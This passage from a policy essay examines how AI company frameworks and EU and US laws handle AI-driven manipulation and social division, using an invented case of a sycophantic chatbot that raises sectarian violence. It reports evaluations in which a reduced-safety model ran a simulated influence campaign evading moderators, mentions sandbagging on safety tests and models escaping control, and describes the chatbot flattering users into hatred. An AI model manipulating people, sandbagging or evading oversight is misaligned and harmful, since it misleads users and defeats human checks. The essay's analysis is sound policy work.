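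In both versions, the evidence is weaker in each lower row of the table. Another experiment on persuasion would strengthen the first row, which is already the best supported. To learn more about the third row, researchers would have to study the people who decide how a disputed election ends. For instance, they could ask serving officers and election officials how they would respond to a forged order or a false report of fraud. They could also compare countries where such officials stayed loyal with countries where they did not.

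## What company frameworks and laws cover

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each list large-scale manipulation as a serious risk in at least one safety document. But only Google DeepMind has a threshold for it in its main safety framework, and none of the three treats social division as a separate risk category. European law covers manipulation, but the main American state laws on catastrophic AI risk do not.

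### How three companies classify manipulation

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* originally tracked persuasion as one of four main dangers, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act autonomously. The second version (2025) dropped persuasion. "Severe harm" now meant the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and a risk had to meet five criteria before the company would track it. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not meet the criteria but did not say which ones it failed. The table applies the five criteria to AI that increases hatred between religious groups.

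| Criterion | What it requires | AI that raises sectarian hatred |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path to severe harm | Arguable: mass killing would probably also need a state or an army |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for harm | Weak: existing tests measure opinions, not violence |
| Severe | Thousands of casualties, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost | Met in the worst cases |
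| Net new | Impossible at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Doubtful: radio and social networks came first, though AI may be cheaper |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly undo it | Mostly not met: hatred builds slowly, and people can act against it |

The last criterion rules out almost any slow harm that people could still repair.

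OpenAI also argued that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions, such as standards for showing where AI-made content came from. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would rely on its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was no longer even a Research Category, OpenAI's label for risks that don't meet the criteria but need more study. His objection has some merit, because those categories include nuclear weapons and models that deliberately underperform in safety tests, and OpenAI did not separately explain why persuasion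 failed this looser standard.

OpenAI returned to manipulation a year later in a different document, published in May 2026 to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks. It sets out tiers of increasingly dangerous abilities for the other three risks, but not for manipulation, where it calls the approach "exploratory". OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may suit manipulation risks better than testing models beforehand.

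Anthropic also covers manipulation in its legal policy, the Frontier Compliance Framework, rather than in its voluntary one. The voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and one for automated research. None concerns persuasion, although a footnote defines catastrophic risk to include "fundamental destabilization of global systems", which could describe severe division across many countries. Anthropic did not mention manipulation when it announced the compliance framework in December 2025, but included it in a July 2026 summary. The company also left manipulation out of a proposal for government regulation. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the proposal's four catastrophic risks as biological weapons, the large-scale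 discovery of cyber vulnerabilities, loss of control and AI that automates its own research.

Google DeepMind goes furthest. In September 2025 it introduced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, meaning an ability that could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts and severe additional harm can reasonably be expected. The company would then have to make a documented safety case before releasing the model widely.

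This level is also exploratory. Google DeepMind recommends the same protection against model theft as it does for biological weapons and cyberattacks, but argues against costlier measures because manipulation does harm more slowly and society can defend itself. Slower harm leaves more time to respond only if someone notices it.

### What the companies test

Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, report tests of influence operations. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary by hugobowne, describes the first version of these tests. A model ran an entire campaign on a simulated social media platform, where it had to get past moderators and opponents. In one scenario, it had to fake a grassroots movement to suppress voting. Anthropic used a version of the model with reduced safety training so that refusals would not hide what it could do.

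In the later card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that such a version scored in the range associated with the second tier of its manipulation threshold. The score is hard to interpret because the test appears saturated, meaning that models already do too well on it for it to separate strong models from stronger ones. The audience was also simulated, so the result doesn't show how many real people the campaign would have persuaded. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic added a test of how the model handles election-related requests over several messages. Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8.

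Google DeepMind (2026) has tested AI manipulation on real people. Its researchers measured participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned each person to a model with explicit steering, a model with non-explicit steering or a comparison without AI. Afterwards they measured attitudes again and looked for changes in behaviour. They distinguish efficacy, which is how well manipulation works, from propensity, which is how readily a model attempts it.

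Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked models to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied on extreme topics, but Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, without any attempt to bypass its safeguards. Yet Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of the company's risk domains. Setting a threshold for dangerous ability evidently doesn't ensure that a model below it will refuse such requests.

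A model that refuses openly extreme requests can still comply with subtler ones. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, argued effectively for conspiracy theories in Costello and colleagues' experiment. None of these tests measures whether ordinary users come to hate another group over months of use.

### What the laws cover

Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, companies should assess harmful manipulation regardless of the priority they would give it themselves. The Code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Anthropic announced that it intended to sign, and OpenAI uses its own governance framework as its public summary under the Code.

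The Code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. It also tells companies to consider hateful and radicalising content when they look for other systemic risks, and sets no minimum death toll for them. An example framework from METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes systemic risks as those that could foreseeably cause large-scale harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. The Code lets companies set their own limits for acceptable risk, but EU officials can challenge their assessments.

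Ranking algorithms fall under a different European law, the Digital Services Act. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess each year how they affect civic discourse, elections and public security, and reduce the risks they find. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

This duty covers a chatbot built into one of these services, but it applies to a separate chatbot only if the Commission designates that chatbot. In 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature, well above the threshold. Smaller services have lighter duties. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes how the company detects illegal and policy-violating content and handles reports from users.

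California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk much more narrowly. The model must materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of these ways:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
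- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses nearly the same definition after amendments in 2026. Neither law lists persuading people to hate or attack one another.

### A chatbot that slowly raises sectarian hatred

Suppose a chatbot has 60 million users in six countries, two of them in the EU. Nobody designed it to spread hatred, but it tends to agree with users who complain about a rival religious group, and it remembers their complaints. Over four years there are 300 sectarian attacks, 100 more than there would have been without it. Each attack kills three people on average, so 900 people die, 300 of them because of the chatbot. The worst attack kills 12 people and seriously injures 20.

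The table assumes in each row that the company is bound by that rule.

| Rule | Does it apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No | It does not track persuasion |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | In part | It lists manipulation but has no tier for a model to reach; monitoring might find the problem |
| Google DeepMind's manipulation level | Probably not | The level covers misuse, and nobody is misusing the chatbot |
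| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No | It has no threshold for persuasion |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably | The company should assess manipulation and radicalising content, and act if it finds the risk unacceptable |
| Digital Services Act | Yes, if the chatbot belongs to a designated service | It covers civic discourse and public security, but only in the EU |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | Every incident is too small, and persuasion is not on the list |

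The European rules come closest to covering the case. They would mainly require the company to look for the problem and respond to it, and would not automatically take the chatbot off the market. The AI Act also bans systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm, but the ban might not cover a chatbot that flatters people because of a flaw in its training.

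A law's geographic reach matters as much as its wording. The Digital Services Act would not protect users in the four countries outside the EU, and the AI Act defines systemic risk partly by its impact on the EU market. Poor states with weak police, where the danger of large-scale killing is greatest, would have to rely on their own laws or the company's goodwill.

If a government had secretly paid to have the chatbot spread hatred, Google DeepMind's level could apply, the AI Act's ban would be easier to enforce, and the government would be breaking most companies' usage policies. SB 53 would still not apply, because the model would only be persuading people.

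### Why single-incident thresholds miss slow harm

Northern Ireland's Troubles killed about 3,500 people over three decades, but no single incident killed more than 50, the threshold in OpenAI's governance framework. The deadliest day was 17 May 1974, when bombs in Dublin and Monaghan killed 33 people. California's law also counts serious injuries, so the 1998 Omagh bombing, which killed 29 people and injured about 220, might have qualified. Most victims died in much smaller attacks.

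Blame is also hard to establish one attack at a time. In the invented case, the share of attacks that would not have happened without the chatbot is:

attributable share = (300 − 200) ÷ 300 = one third

Without further evidence, an investigator would have to conclude that each attack would probably have happened anyway. After 300 such investigations, the chatbot would appear to have caused no attacks, although it caused 100. The effect shows up only in the totals, for instance if attacks rose where many people used the chatbot and stayed level elsewhere.

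Harm can also come from several companies' models combined. When deciding whether a release is acceptable, Google DeepMind considers whether other public models have similar abilities and weaker safeguards, since one more model may then add little risk. This is reasonable for a single release. But if five companies had equally flattering chatbots, each could conclude that its own added little risk, even if the five together raised hostility a good deal.

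Lawmakers still have good reasons to base laws on incidents. An incident has a date, a place and a number of victims, so a company knows when it must report one and a court can check whether it did. A cumulative threshold, such as 200 extra deaths in a year, would cover slow harm, but someone would have to estimate how many people would have died without the AI. UN investigators could not make this kind of estimate for Facebook in Myanmar. A rise in violence might therefore work better as a reason to open an investigation than as proof that a company broke the law.

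### Reasons for leaving manipulation out

The evidence that AI persuasion leads to violence is weak, and a company that delays a useful model needs some reason to think the delay will prevent harm. But companies do not always wait for proof. OpenAI has treated some models as having crossed a capability threshold, without direct evidence, because it could not rule out that they had. Extra caution about biological weapons is defensible because a pathogen can spread without anyone choosing to spread it, whereas hatred kills only if many people choose to act on it. This difference justifies giving manipulation a lower priority, but it is still worth studying.

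In the United States, free speech protections are a serious obstacle to regulation. The Supreme Court held in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) that the government may punish someone for advocating violence only if the words are meant to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to do so. Speech that gradually builds hatred over several years does not meet that test. Courts can also block laws that only require companies to publish information. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social networks to report how they define and moderate hate speech and extremism.

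Courts might treat a chatbot's output differently from a person's speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that the chatbot's output was speech. But users also have a right to receive ideas, and a law against "divisive" answers would affect them whether or not the chatbot had any rights.

Companies can also address manipulation through usage policies, which prohibit particular uses of a model. These policies work well against covert campaigns, because a company can close a propagandist's account without first estimating how many people might die. They are poorly suited to the sectarian chatbot, whose users break no rule by complaining about their neighbours. Usage policies also depend on the company's willingness to enforce them.

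Company policies can be worded very broadly. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause in Anthropic's policy against rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views, sow division". Read literally, this could cover a civil rights speech or an ordinary election leaflet. A company can interpret such a clause sensibly, and an unhappy customer can go to a competitor, but a government's critics would not have that option if the same words were written into criminal law.

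### The danger of too much control

Authoritarian governments already use laws against extremism to silence people who threaten nobody. Russia's Supreme Court banned the Jehovah's Witnesses, a pacifist group, as an extremist organisation in 2017, and a Moscow court did the same to opposition leader Alexei Navalny's organisations in 2021. In the Chinese region of Xinjiang, "de-extremification" rules from 2017 list "abnormal" beards and refusing to watch state television as signs of extremism. The authorities there detained perhaps a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims. The campaign took basic rights from far more people than had ever supported violence in the region.

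AI would make such powers more effective. A government that could order chatbots to avoid divisive answers could also find out who was asking the questions, and change the answers without anyone outside the company knowing. Suppose the company in the invented case retrained its chatbot to make users like the other religious group. Most people would welcome the result, but the company would still be changing the beliefs of 60 million people, few of whom would know. A ruler could use the same system, built to prevent extremism, to make people accept the end of elections, which could help make a dictatorship permanent.

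Democracies can overreach too. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election two days before the run-off, after intelligence reports of a covert online campaign for Călin Georgescu, the nationalist who had come first. The campaign may well have been real, but nobody had measured how many votes it changed. The Venice Commission, which advises European countries on constitutional law, later warned that courts should not annul elections based on classified intelligence alone. Romania held a new election in May 2025, but the authorities had barred Georgescu from running. A government that wanted to stay in power could use the same reasoning to annul an election and then never hold a new one.

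The laws on AI risk do little about misuse by governments. SB 53 excludes lawful activity by the US federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, and the EU's AI Act does not cover systems used only for national security.

Germany limits who can ban a political party, and when. Only the constitutional court can do so, and it has banned two parties, both in the 1950s. In 2017 it refused to ban the far-right National Democratic Party because the party was too weak to have a realistic chance of achieving its unconstitutional aims. This test protects harmless fringe parties, but it could delay a ban on a fast-growing movement until it is too late.

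The Rabat Plan of Action, which experts drew up in a UN process in 2012, sets a high bar for treating incitement to hatred as a crime. Under the plan, courts should weigh the context, the speaker's standing, the intent, the content, the reach and the likelihood of harm. These factors help separate an angry pamphlet from a call to attack people. They are hard to apply to a chatbot, which has no public standing, may have no intent, and reaches people through millions of different private conversations.

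Anthropic proposes that governments be able to block dangerous AI releases, but it also asks for protection against "overbroad discretion". Its proposal would keep most state laws in force alongside any federal regime, so that no single government would hold all the power. The proposal's short list of risks is also a safeguard, because officials would find it harder to label a critic's chatbot a biological weapons risk than to call it divisive. This is probably the best argument for keeping social division out of laws that let governments block AI models.

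A duty to measure chatbots' effects and publish the results would be harder to abuse. The largest chatbot companies could give independent researchers enough protected data to compare hostility among users with hostility among similar non-users. The Digital Services Act already gives approved researchers a right to some data from very large platforms. In the invented case, this comparison might reveal the problem within a year or two. The company could then train its chatbot to stop agreeing with unsupported accusations against any religious group, and no official would have to decide which group was right.
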